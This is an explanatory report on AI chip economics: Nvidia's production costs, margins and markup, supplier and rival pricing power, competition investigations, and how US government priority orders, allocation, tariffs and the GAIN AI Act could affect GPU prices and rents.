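A company without competitors sells fewer chips, at a higher price, than competing companies would. Suppose it can sell 10 chips at $35,000 each, and must cut the price of every chip by $2,000 for each extra one it sells. The 11th chip sells for $33,000 but reduces revenue from the other 10 by $20,000, so it adds only $13,000 in total. The 12th adds $9,000 and the 13th adds $5,000. If a chip costs $6,400 to make, the company stops at 12 and charges $31,000. Competing sellers would keep adding chips until the price was much closer to $6,400.

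The Lerner index, named after the economist Abba Lerner, measures this gap:

L = (P − MC)/P

P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The index is zero when the price equals the marginal cost, and approaches 1 as the marginal cost becomes very small relative to the price.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives an estimate of the cost.

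| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power parts, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |

Nvidia and its suppliers publish almost none of these prices, so Epoch AI gave each a plausible range and ran a simulation. Epoch AI priced memory at about $15 a gigabyte and a processor wafer at $17,000. About 65 dies of this size fit on a wafer, and if 60% of them work, each working die costs about $440. The least certain item is the loss in packaging, which Epoch AI puts at $420 to $1,700. A package that fails its test wastes the processors and memory inside it, and most of the value lost is memory. With those losses included, memory accounts for about 57% of the cost of a B200.

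B200s reportedly sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At a marginal cost of $6,400, the Lerner index is (30,000 − 6,400)/30,000 = 0.79 at the lower price and 0.84 at the higher one.

In theory, the index also shows how strongly buyers react to price. A seller that can make as many chips as it likes earns the most when L = 1/e, where e is the elasticity of demand for its own product. An index of 0.79 to 0.84 implies an elasticity of about 1.2 to 1.3, above the 0.5 to 1 that seems reasonable for total demand for compute over a year. One possible explanation is that buyers respond more to Nvidia's price than to the price of compute in general, because some can switch to other chips. Nvidia may also charge less than it could. But the formula doesn't apply to a seller that has run out of chips, so these figures are weak evidence for either explanation.

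### Why Nvidia earns less than 80%

The $6,400 estimate covers only the chip module. Most Blackwell revenue comes from boards, servers and racks that contain many other parts, and Nvidia probably earns less on those. Its company-wide margin was about 73% when Epoch AI made the estimate.

The estimate also leaves out the cost of research, software and sales staff. Including it would make a fairly small difference, because Nvidia spreads it over so many chips. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, operating expenses were $8.4 billion in the quarter to July 2026, on revenue of $96.2 billion. Operating profit was still 66% of revenue.

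### Why a high margin does not reveal its cause

Suppose that 1,000 people own one B200 each, nobody can make any more, and 1,000 buyers are willing to pay at least $35,000. Every chip would sell for about $35,000. The Lerner index would be 0.82 even though no owner has any market power, because the entire gap between price and cost would be scarcity rent.

Changes over time are more informative than the level of the margin.

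| Why the chip price rises | Vendor's gross margin | Chips sold | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor raises its markup | Rises | Fewer than factories could make | Short |
| Demand exceeds what factories can make | Rises, if the vendor raises its price | As many as factories can make | Long, if the price rises too little |
| Parts cost more | Usually falls | Slightly fewer | Unchanged |

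Nvidia's gross margin was 72.4% in the quarter to July 2025 and 75.0% a year later. Even if the parts in its products cost the same in both quarters, a price rise of only about 10% would account for that change. Nvidia's revenue doubled over the same period, and its customers faced long waits. This fits a shortage in which Nvidia charged less than customers would have paid.

Chip owners collected much of the difference. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction. She also said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Nvidia benefits when buyers believe its chips hold their value, but the rent indexes also show large increases.

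Nvidia's markup is too small to explain the jump in B200 rent in spring 2026. At a price of $35,000, Nvidia's gross markup on a B200 is $28,600. With the loan terms and 70% use assumed in the earlier cost-floor example, that adds about $1.21 to the cost of each busy hour. Ornn's B200 rent rose by $2.64 in about six weeks, more than twice that amount. The markup does raise the cost floor, which would fall by about 94 cents an hour if Nvidia charged only twice its production cost.

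Nvidia's gaming chips offer a rough comparison because they face stronger rivals and milder shortages. S&P Global (2026) puts their gross margin at 58.5% in the quarter to July 2026. At that margin, a chip that costs $6,400 to make would sell for about $15,400. But gaming chips use cheaper memory and Nvidia leads that market too, so the comparison can't separate how much of the gap with AI chips comes from scarcity and how much from weaker rivals.

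A vendor could also create a shortage by ordering too few parts years in advance. This is hard to rule out for Nvidia because its early orders are not public in enough detail, but its recent orders suggest the opposite.

### Nvidia's results and commitments in 2026

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2028 covers most of calendar 2027. The figures below come from Nvidia's commentary and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

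| Period | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to July 2025 | $46.7 billion | 72.4% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 74.9% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |
| Quarter to January 2027, forecast | about $130 billion | 71–72% |
| Fiscal 2028, forecast | about 75% more than in fiscal 2027 | 72–73% |

Kress called the 71% to 72% margin forecast the low point. The forecast has two explanations: Nvidia is filling existing orders at the old prices while its parts cost more, and it is starting to ship Rubin chips, which Observer reports had already lowered the margin slightly in October.

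Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and factory capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware reports that the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts. Nvidia expects to spend $69 billion of the $390 billion by January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion after that.

With these commitments, Nvidia has already promised to buy about as much as it expects to need for all of fiscal 2028. Its forecasts imply revenue of about $740 billion that year, and a margin of 72% to 73% would leave direct costs of $200 billion to $208 billion. Some of the parts, however, will go into chips that it sells later.

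Nvidia's commitments to buy parts are poor evidence that it is holding back output. They could also lower prices later. If demand fell, Nvidia would still have to pay for the parts, so each chip it sold would cost it very little extra and it would have a strong reason to cut prices.

### The server price rises planned for early 2027

*Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, August 2026) reported that companies that build Nvidia servers had told large cloud customers to expect price increases of more than 15% in many cases. The new prices apply to systems shipped from early 2027, including Rubin and Blackwell, and depend on how much memory each system contains. Ford and King's sources attributed the increases to the cost of memory. According to The Information, many cloud providers have in turn raised prices for AI developers.

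Rising memory costs could account for much of a 15% price increase. TrendForce forecasts a 121% rise in HBM prices for 2027. For a B200, a rise of that size would add about $3,500 to the cost of memory, and about $4,400 to the cost of the chip once packaging losses are included. Passing on the $4,400 would raise a $35,000 price by 12.5%. Servers also contain ordinary memory, which has become more expensive too. But part of the 121% probably comes from a shift to newer, more expensive kinds of HBM, so the increase for a B200 could be smaller.

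Nvidia's statements are consistent with this account. Kress said in August that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher in 2027, according to Manufacturing Dive. Nvidia also plans new prices for fiscal 2028, though it has not said which products will change or by how much. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Huang attributed the lower margin forecast for the following year to absorbing higher costs.

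"Absorbing" costs can mean several things. Suppose a product sells for 100 and costs 25 to make, a gross margin of 75%, and the cost then rises by 7.5 to 32.5. Pass-through is how much the seller raises its price in response.

| New price | Gross profit per unit | Gross margin | When a seller might choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.5 | 67.5% | It has a fixed number of chips and already charges all the market will bear |
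| 103.75 | 71.25 | 68.7% | It has no rivals, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises |
| 107.5 | 75 | 69.8% | It passes on the extra cost and nothing more |
| 115 | 82.5 | 71.7% | It passes on twice the extra cost |
| 130 | 97.5 | 75% | It keeps its percentage margin |

When the price rises from 100 to 115, the percentage margin falls by more than three points, but the seller earns 10% more on each unit. A lower gross margin is therefore weak evidence that a vendor is giving up profit. It would also be wrong to attribute the whole price rise to higher costs, because half of it is additional profit.

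A seller already charging the highest price at which it could sell a fixed number of chips could not raise that price just because memory became more expensive. So if Nvidia's customers accept the new prices without ordering less, the old prices were probably below the market-clearing level.

The 71.7% in this illustration falls within Nvidia's forecast of 71% to 72%, but the match proves nothing because the forecast covers the quarter ending in January 2027, when Nvidia will mostly be charging the old prices. The reported increases apply to servers shipped after that.

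Nvidia's direct costs were $25.20 per $100 of sales in the October quarter. If its gross margin fell to 71.5% at unchanged prices, those costs would be $28.50. If prices then rose by 15% and the margin recovered to 72.5%, the same products would sell for $115 and cost $31.60. Gross profit would be $83.40, about 11% more than the original $74.80, even though the margin was lower than in the October quarter. This assumes that Nvidia itself raises prices by 15% and that the mix of products doesn't change, though the move to Rubin makes the second assumption doubtful.

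### The pricing power of memory makers and TSMC

Ford and King see the price rises as a sign of how much power the three large memory makers have gained. Even the industry's most dominant company could not absorb their increases and hold its own prices steady. Raising the HBM price adds almost nothing to the memory makers' costs, because they make the same memory in the same plants. Nearly all of the extra $3,500 on a B200 would therefore be profit for them.

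Like Nvidia's profits, the memory makers' profits could come from scarcity or from a deliberate markup. The memory makers cannot add plants before late 2027 or 2028, so scarcity alone could produce these prices. Idle production lines would be evidence of a deliberate markup, as would delays in building new plants after customers had offered to pay for them. Samsung's move to multiyear contracts and the offers to SK Hynix suggest that both companies can finance new capacity, so how quickly they build it would be useful evidence.

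TSMC charges much less than it could. Epoch AI estimates that it receives about $2,000 for the processors and packaging in a working B200, or around 6% of a $35,000 price. Nvidia keeps about 82%. TSMC cannot meet demand, but it has mostly rationed wafers instead of raising prices until demand fell. If it doubled its prices for wafers and packaging, a B200 would cost about $2,200 more to make. Nvidia could pay that and still profit on each chip, so TSMC has room to take a larger share of Nvidia's margin. Customers would pay more only to the extent that Nvidia passed on the increase.

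### Rival chips and large buyers

A rival chip limits Nvidia's price even if few customers buy it, because customers can threaten to switch. The limit is tighter when the rival chip does more work. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) describes an argument by Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang that customers would lose money on a competitor's chips even if the chips were free.

Suppose a data centre with a fixed power supply can earn $100 with Nvidia's chips or $50 with a rival's, because Nvidia's produce twice as many tokens per watt. If the rival's chips are free, Nvidia's are the better choice as long as they cost less than $50. If the rival charges $10, Nvidia can charge up to $60. Huang's claim therefore holds only when Nvidia's chips do much more work per watt and cost less than the extra revenue they bring in. Even then, the rival's price limits what Nvidia can charge.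 The argument is strongest where power is the main constraint, but in 2026 memory and wafers were scarcer for most large buyers.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own chips but still buy from Nvidia. Google also sells TPU systems to other companies, and Observer reports that these sales contributed to Google Cloud's 103% revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure already run Nvidia's Rubin racks, and CIO Dive reports that Amazon's cloud division agreed in August to install two million more Nvidia GPUs.

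Nvidia's sales to the hyperscalers grew 71% in the year to October 2026, while sales to AI clouds, industrial firms and other companies grew 195%. The hyperscalers' share of its data-centre revenue fell from about 69% to 56%. Their own chips may have replaced some purchases from Nvidia, though the rapid growth of neoclouds would have lowered the share anyway. If in-house chips were a strong check on prices, Nvidia would probably have cut its margin to keep its largest customers, but it has not needed to. When an analyst asked in November whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share, Kress largely avoided the question.

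During a shortage, rivals do less to limit Nvidia's prices because they need the same wafers and memory. Ford and King point out that the hyperscalers can rely on their own chips only if they can get enough memory. A buyer that wants to leave Nvidia may therefore find the alternatives sold out too. As wafer and memory supply expands, competition should limit Nvidia's prices more.

Contracts give buyers some short-term protection. Nvidia kept to the prices in existing purchase orders even as its costs rose, which delayed price increases by several months. Price changes in new orders are therefore an earlier signal than Nvidia's reported revenue or margin.

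### Old chips and the Coase conjecture

A company that sells durable goods also competes with the goods it has already sold and those it will sell later. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that this could force even a monopolist to charge a competitive price. Litowitz and colleagues apply his argument to AI chips.

Suppose some customers value a GPU at $40,000 and others at $20,000. After selling to the first group, the vendor will want to cut its price to $20,000 to reach the others. Customers in the first group can see this coming. If they wait, they gain $40,000 − $20,000, but they gain it later, so they multiply it by a factor d that measures how patient they are. They will buy now only if the price is at most

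P = d × 20,000 + (1 − d) × 40,000

If buyers hardly mind waiting and d is 0.9, the vendor can charge at most $22,000 now. If d is 0.5, it can charge up to $30,000. If buyers need the chip immediately and d is 0.2, it can charge up to $36,000.

Nvidia's rapid release schedule should make waiting for the next chip attractive. It introduced Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026, and plans Feynman for 2028. Litowitz and colleagues say that each generation offers about five times the previous one's throughput for running models. A customer with a working Hopper cluster has already paid for it and still earns money from it, so Nvidia must make the new chip good enough or cheap enough to justify replacing it.

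So far, the expectation of faster chips has had only a weak effect on Nvidia's pricing. Its gross margin stayed near 75%, and Epoch AI's price for the H100 fell only 13% between 2023 and 2025. Litowitz and colleagues attribute this to the shortage, since a customer who waits may lose business and still not get the new chip. They expect margins to shrink when supply catches up and the market for used chips grows.

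Used chips did little to restrain prices in 2026 because the rents they earned were rising. An owner who can renew a Hopper rental at twice the old rate has no reason to sell the chip cheaply. If prices for used H100s fell while new chips were easy to buy, that would suggest the Coase effect had begun to work.

Coase noted another limit to the argument, which is that a monopolist can avoid the problem by leasing its product, because it then bears the loss when a later price cut makes the product less valuable. Nvidia has moved a little in this direction. It has $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds under which it sells them hardware and also receives a share of the rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum. Nvidia therefore collects some of the scarcity rent that would otherwise go to chip owners, and gains when rental prices are high.

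### Software, reserved capacity and control over supply

Most AI software runs on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A customer that switches to another chip has to rewrite and test some of its code. If this costs $5 million and a rival's chip is $7,000 (20%) cheaper than a $35,000 Nvidia chip, switching saves money only for a customer that buys more than about 700 chips. Software lock-in therefore protects Nvidia's prices mainly with smaller customers, because hyperscalers can spread the cost of switching over hundreds of thousands of chips.

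Nvidia's supply commitments leave less memory and packaging capacity for other chip designers now, but they can also lead suppliers to build more plants. The commitments may therefore raise prices in 2027 and lower them several years later. It is useful to check whether the capacity Nvidia reserves is new. Besides its contracts with TSMC and the memory makers, Nvidia has agreements with packaging firms and with makers of substrates, the base layers that chips sit on. Kress has said that Nvidia may lend suppliers money or pay them in advance to expand.

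In a shortage, the vendor also decides which customers get chips. If a GPU sells for $35,000 but a customer would pay $45,000, the right to buy one is worth $10,000 to that customer. The vendor can collect that value without raising the GPU's price, for example by favouring customers who also buy its network equipment. A GPU price index would not show this, but the vendor's total gross profit per GPU would rise. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that US officials have explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations to customers who bought its networking products and processors from Groq, a chip start-up whose technology it licensed in 2025. The report relies on two unnamed people, and Nvidia declined to comment.

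Nvidia also helps some customers finance their data centres. Its maximum exposure under guarantees reached $118 billion in October 2026, of which $105 billion supports a campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) explains that Nvidia would have to cover the lease payments of some cloud companies if they defaulted. Such a guarantee works like a discount that doesn't appear on the invoice, because it lowers the customer's borrowing or leasing costs. It can also add to demand by allowing companies with weak credit to compete for chips. Kress said in November that Nvidia would be more selective about this support, so some neoclouds may find it harder to expand in 2027 even if chip prices stay the same.

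### Competition cases

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, describes a supply chain with few suppliers at most levels and high barriers to new ones. According to its study, powerful firms could shut out competitors by bundling products, partnering with firms at other levels of the chain or buying small potential rivals. The study also finds that competition authorities in member countries have taken little action so far. Many of the purchases and partnerships are too small for ordinary merger rules to cover, so the OECD recommends more flexible rules and more technical staff.

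These authorities mostly investigate how a company treats rivals and customers. US law does not forbid a high price in itself. The European Union prohibits excessive prices by dominant companies, but National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026) notes that the guidelines the EU adopted in September 2026 cover only conduct that excludes competitors. A successful case would therefore lower chip prices indirectly, by making it easier for customers to switch to rivals, and only if those rivals could get enough memory and wafers to meet the demand.

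**United States.** The Justice Department began a broad investigation of Nvidia under President Biden and has continued it under President Trump. NDTV reports that officials have asked about Nvidia's sales practices, its investments and whether it has pressured customers. They have also asked about its planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models, and whether Nvidia could use the site to harm rivals. Such investigations often take years and may end without a lawsuit. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*, Semafor also reported an antitrust investigation of Nvidia in November, possibly the same one, but did not say what it covered.

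In March 2026 the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said officials were examining the whole AI supply chain. Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big Tech* lists Nvidia's dominance in GPUs among their concerns, but the EU had no formal case against Nvidia at that point. A dispute described in Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026) may matter more in the near term. EU merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU revenue. In 2024 the EU reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a small Israeli software company, even though the deal fell below that threshold. Nvidia challenged the EU's right to do so, and the EU's court is due to rule in December 2026. A win for Nvidia would make it harder for the EU to review the Hugging Face purchase, because Hugging Face earns only about $150 million a year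 in total.

French officials raided Nvidia's offices in 2023, and in June 2024 the competition authority warned that the industry depended too heavily on CUDA. Assodigitale's *Nvidia verso la chiusura dell’indagine antitrust francese su GPU e software CUDA* reports that the investigation is close to its end, though the authority has published no charges. The authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Based on Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2027, the maximum fine would be about $42 billion, or two months of profit at the October quarter's rate. An order to open CUDA to rival chips would probably affect prices more than a fine would.

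China's market regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 into Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment. The regulator had approved the purchase on conditions that included a ban on forced bundling. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated those conditions and China's anti-monopoly law, and said it would investigate further. US export rules already limit what Nvidia can sell in China, so a penalty there would have little effect on chip prices elsewhere.

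## Judging the effect of government priority, allocation and seizure

In a shortage, Nvidia decides which customers get its chips first. A government can take over part of that decision by buying chips for its own programmes, taxing some sales, ordering companies to serve it first, deciding how many chips each buyer may have, or seizing chips. These measures add few chips in the first year or two, so other buyers must share what is left. How much more they pay depends on the size of the government's share and on whether the people using it would have bought compute anyway.

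### Five kinds of action, from weakest to strongest

Most of the American powers come from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

| Action | Legal basis in the United States | Use on AI chips or compute | Effect on other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy or state purchase | Ordinary budgets, or Title III of the Defense Production Act | Public compute schemes in India and South Korea | Small, unless the state buys a large share |
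| Tariff or revenue share | National-security tariffs under a 1962 trade law | A 25% US tariff since January 2026 on chips meant for other countries | Higher prices for buyers who pay it, perhaps slightly lower prices for the rest |
| Priority order | Title I of the act | Routine for military goods, software and IT services | Longer waits |
| Allocation order | Title I of the act | No known US case; China steers some buyers to domestic chips | Potentially a large price rise outside the scheme |
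| Seizure | No general power in the act since 1953 | No known case for AI chips | As for allocation, plus less investment |

### How one market comes to have two prices

Suppose customers rent 100 million GPU-hours a month at $2.40 each and nobody can add chips. The state then takes 20 million of those hours for new work of its own and pays the old rate. Everyone else still wants 100 million hours at $2.40, but only 80 million remain. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, the market rent for those hours rises 56%, to 2.40 × (100/80)^(1/0.5) = $3.75.

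The official price stays at $2.40 because a contract or an order fixes it and nobody bids against the state. Buyers outside the state allocation bear all the adjustment. An index that follows the official price would show no change, an index of private deals would show a 56% rise, and an average over all hours would rise 45% to $3.48.

The scheme raises chip owners' monthly income from $240 million to $348 million, even though the state pays them the old rate. They would earn still more if the state paid $3.75, so they have a reason to resist the controlled price, but customers outside the scheme bear the cost.

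Users inside the scheme now hold compute worth $1.35 an hour more than they pay for it. If the rules allow resale, those with less valuable work will sell, the outside price will fall back, and the state's programme will shrink. Such a scheme therefore needs a ban on resale, and a grey market in state compute would be good evidence that the scheme's price and the outside price have moved apart.

### When state use replaces private use

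The 56% figure assumes that none of the state's users would otherwise have rented chip time. If they would have rented the same 20 million hours themselves, demand outside the scheme falls by as much as supply, and the outside price doesn't change.

| Share of the state's hours that replaces private purchases | Price rise if elasticity is 0.5 | If elasticity is 1 | If elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
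| None | 56% | 25% | 12% |
| Half | 27% | 13% | 6% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A new military cluster is close to the first row. A university scheme for researchers who previously rented GPUs with their grants is closer to the last row, although they probably use more compute when it is cheap than they would otherwise have bought.

The government's share should also be measured against all the chips in service, not one year's sales. On the earlier estimates, companies will sell about 29 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will have sold 49 million in total. A government that took 20% of the year's sales would hold 5.8 million, or 12% of the total. If all its uses were new and the elasticity were 0.5, rents would rise by about 29%, rather than the 56% implied by a 20% share.

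At Blackwell prices of roughly $11,000 per H100-equivalent, those chips would cost about $65 billion, not including servers and buildings. Most governments could not fund that from an ordinary budget. A takeover on this scale would probably need a government order, so it would depend on what the law allows.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The act originally gave the president seven sets of powers. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. The other three remain. Title I covers priority and allocation orders. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production. Title VII includes the powers to demand information from companies and to approve voluntary agreements between competitors. President Biden used the information power to make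 AI developers report on their training runs.

Priority orders are routine. *Defense Production Act* (Russell, 2025), testimony from Congress's audit office, reports more than 2.5 million of them in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, about 360,000 a year. Nearly all were for military goods, such as parts for aircraft and ships. A priority order doesn't let the government pay less. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) notes that nothing in the Defense Production Act makes a company accept less than fair market value, but that nobody has defined fair value in an emergency.

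These orders have two ranks, DX and DO. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of commercial orders. A company that receives a rated order can pass the rating on to its suppliers, so its orders for parts also get priority.

Rated orders delay deliveries to other customers. Suppose a vendor ships 500,000 chips a month and has a six-month backlog. A rated order for 50,000 chips delays everyone behind it by about three days. The vendor's list prices need not change, and no price index would record the delay. Only a very large order, or a long series of orders, would noticeably raise rents.

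The rating also has to reach the supplier of the scarce part. Russell found that companies did not always understand their duty to pass ratings down the supply chain. For AI chips, Title I is also limited because it applies to companies in the United States, while TSMC and SK Hynix make most of the processors and much of the memory in Asia. An order to Nvidia can change who gets finished chips, but it can't by itself make TSMC or SK Hynix produce more.

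### Compelled contracts and allocation

Title I lets the president prioritize contracts, "require acceptance and performance" of them, and allocate materials, services and facilities. The last two powers are much less certain than the first.

The dispute over compelled contracts is whether the government can make a company supply something it does not already sell. Baker reads the text as ambiguous. Some agencies interpret it broadly, but the Commerce Department's rules normally let a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply. The government would therefore have a solid legal basis for ordering Nvidia's standard servers, but not for ordering the company to design a different chip.

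The language on allocation is very broad, and lets the president allocate "upon such conditions" as seem necessary. But before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. GPUs might well have met the first of these two tests in 2026.

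There are few past cases to judge from. Russell found only one allocation order in the seven years, which covered medical supplies such as protective equipment from April 2020 to June 2021. Before that, the power had hardly been used since the Korean War. Baker thought the government might one day use Title I to secure cloud computing, and wanted Congress to settle the scope of the power before a crisis.

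Under the law, a president can also allocate chips but can no longer cap the price of the remainder. The worked example assumes both conditions. A president who took a fifth of supply for new uses would need new legislation to stop the price of the other four-fifths from rising.

### The 2026 threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted those limits removed by that Friday. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three demands the government might have made.

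The first is priority access to the same service that other customers get, which is established law and was not in dispute. The second is Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could argue that it offers no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government here. The third is a model retrained without its built-in safeguards, which looks much more like a new product and would raise free-speech questions.

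When the deadline passed, President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, so the dispute did not produce a court ruling on these powers.

The same three steps apply to compute. A rated order for GPU time on a cloud company's normal terms would be easy to defend. An order for compute on terms the provider offers to nobody, such as removing existing tenants, would be contested. An order to build a new kind of cluster would be the hardest to defend. Because refusing a valid order carries criminal penalties, Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court to intervene within days.

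The threat of a government order can also affect supply, even if the government never issues one. Baker describes how the Biden administration got most of what it wanted in vaccine supply through consultation and priority contracts, without invoking allocation. A forecaster who counts only formal orders may therefore miss state influence on who gets chips. Unexplained delays to commercial deliveries would be a better sign of that influence.

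### A public cloud under the act

*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes that a president use the Act to obtain GPUs for a government-owned cloud, which would compete with private clouds and support public research. Title III would allow the purchase, since GPUs probably count as an industrial resource or critical technology. Title I would give the order priority over other customers' orders.

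To make the purchase, the president must find that the chips are essential to national defence, that the market would not supply enough of them, and that Title III is the most practical remedy. Spending above $50 million needs an act of Congress. But the president can waive these conditions in a national emergency or to prevent a severe shortfall, and often does.

Money is a harder limit. The fund that pays for Title III can carry over no more than $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriation, and Congress added $588 million in fiscal 2024. That $588 million would buy about 53,000 H100-equivalents at $11,000 each, or 0.1% of all those sold by the end of 2026. At an elasticity of 0.5, the purchase would raise rents by about 0.2%. Dodge rightly accepts that the purchase could displace important private uses in the near term, but at this scale the effect on other buyers would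 be very small.

The budget could grow, since the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion under the act for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The largest listed items are chemicals, minerals and munitions, not chips. As a generous upper limit, if Congress granted the whole sum and the department spent it all on chips, it could buy about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and rents would rise by about 12%.

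### Whether the act is still in force

The Defense Production Act is still in force, but most of it expires on 11 December 2026. The short-term funding law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September, and President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). A few provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

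Congress has let the rest of the Defense Production Act lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's note to contractors, predicted that losing the priority system would have the widest effect. A lapse would probably last weeks or months, so it should not change a forecast for 2027 much.

The DPA Modernization Act would extend the Defense Production Act until September 2031, but the president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by August it had no companion bill in the Senate. The emergency requirement may restrain presidents less than it seems to, because they declare national emergencies themselves. A national energy emergency has been in effect since January 2025.

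The Trump administration has used the other titles of the Defense Production Act freely. In June 2026 it invoked the act to let weapons makers plan production together (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). In October it offered oil refineries up to $150 million (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

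Two of these routes could affect compute without an allocation order. A voluntary agreement could let chip companies share out scarce supply with some protection from antitrust law. A March 2026 executive order gave the energy secretary clearer authority to use the act on energy supply, and the law firm Covington (2026) thinks this could matter for data centres' power supply. More power would lower rents only where a lack of electricity is keeping chips idle.

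### Tariffs and revenue shares on chips

On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of advanced AI chips that are not for use in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026). Trump had already said the government would receive 25% of Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. Chips bound for China must pass through the United States for testing, so the government can collect the money there.

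The tariff makes American customers more attractive. If Nvidia can sell a chip in the United States for $30,000, it needs $37,500 from a Chinese customer to earn the same amount after a 25% duty on the $30,000. Any chips the tariff keeps in the United States add to domestic supply, so it should lower American rents slightly, if it affects them at all.

A tariff on chips for American use would do the opposite. A 25% tariff on a $35,000 chip is $8,750, which would add about 37 cents to the cost of each busy hour on the earlier assumptions. During a shortage, the chip's owner would absorb most of that at first, because rents are already as high as customers will pay. Later, owners would buy fewer chips and rents would rise. The Supreme Court struck down most of the administration's emergency tariffs in early 2026, but the chip tariff rests on a different law.

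### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have given American buyers first call on AI chips meant for China and about two dozen other "countries of concern". It worked through export licences. Under the House text, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the government would have refused a licence unless the seller certified that it had

- announced the planned sale publicly and given American buyers at least 15 days to ask for the chips
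- preferred any American buyer who accepted the same terms and took real steps towards the purchase within 15 business days
- no backlog of American requests for those chips or comparable ones, and no reason to foresee one in the next 12 months
- not offered foreign buyers better prices or terms

The Senate version added a further promise that the foreign buyer would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside the buyer's home market, according to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*.

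The bill was weaker than an allocation order in one respect, because the House text barred officials from choosing between American buyers and left that choice to the seller. It was stronger than it looks in another, because the backlog condition would have applied even if nobody used the right of first refusal. Nvidia's customers were waiting months for chips in 2026, so a seller could hardly have signed the certificate, and the bill would have worked as an export ban for as long as the shortage lasted.

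Supporters of the GAIN AI Act argued that American companies, especially start-ups, were waiting behind Chinese technology giants for chips. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS said in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that every chip sold to China is one that a buyer elsewhere doesn't get, because TSMC has had more willing customers than chips since 2022.

Nvidia called the bill an attempt to solve a problem that does not exist, since the chips it sold to China were less advanced than the ones its American customers wanted. This argument was fairly strong in 2025 but weaker in 2026, when high-bandwidth memory was the tightest limit on supply, because memory used in chips for China could not go into other chips.

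Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) raised different objections. It argued that foreign buyers will offer less if they know an American buyer can take over the deal at the last minute, which would lower the price of American chips and help foreign rivals. It also objected that the backlog test depends on "commercially standard" delivery times, which nobody has defined. Finally, it argued that American AI was increasingly limited by power rather than chips, citing October 2025 statements by Amazon's chief executive and Microsoft's finance chief.

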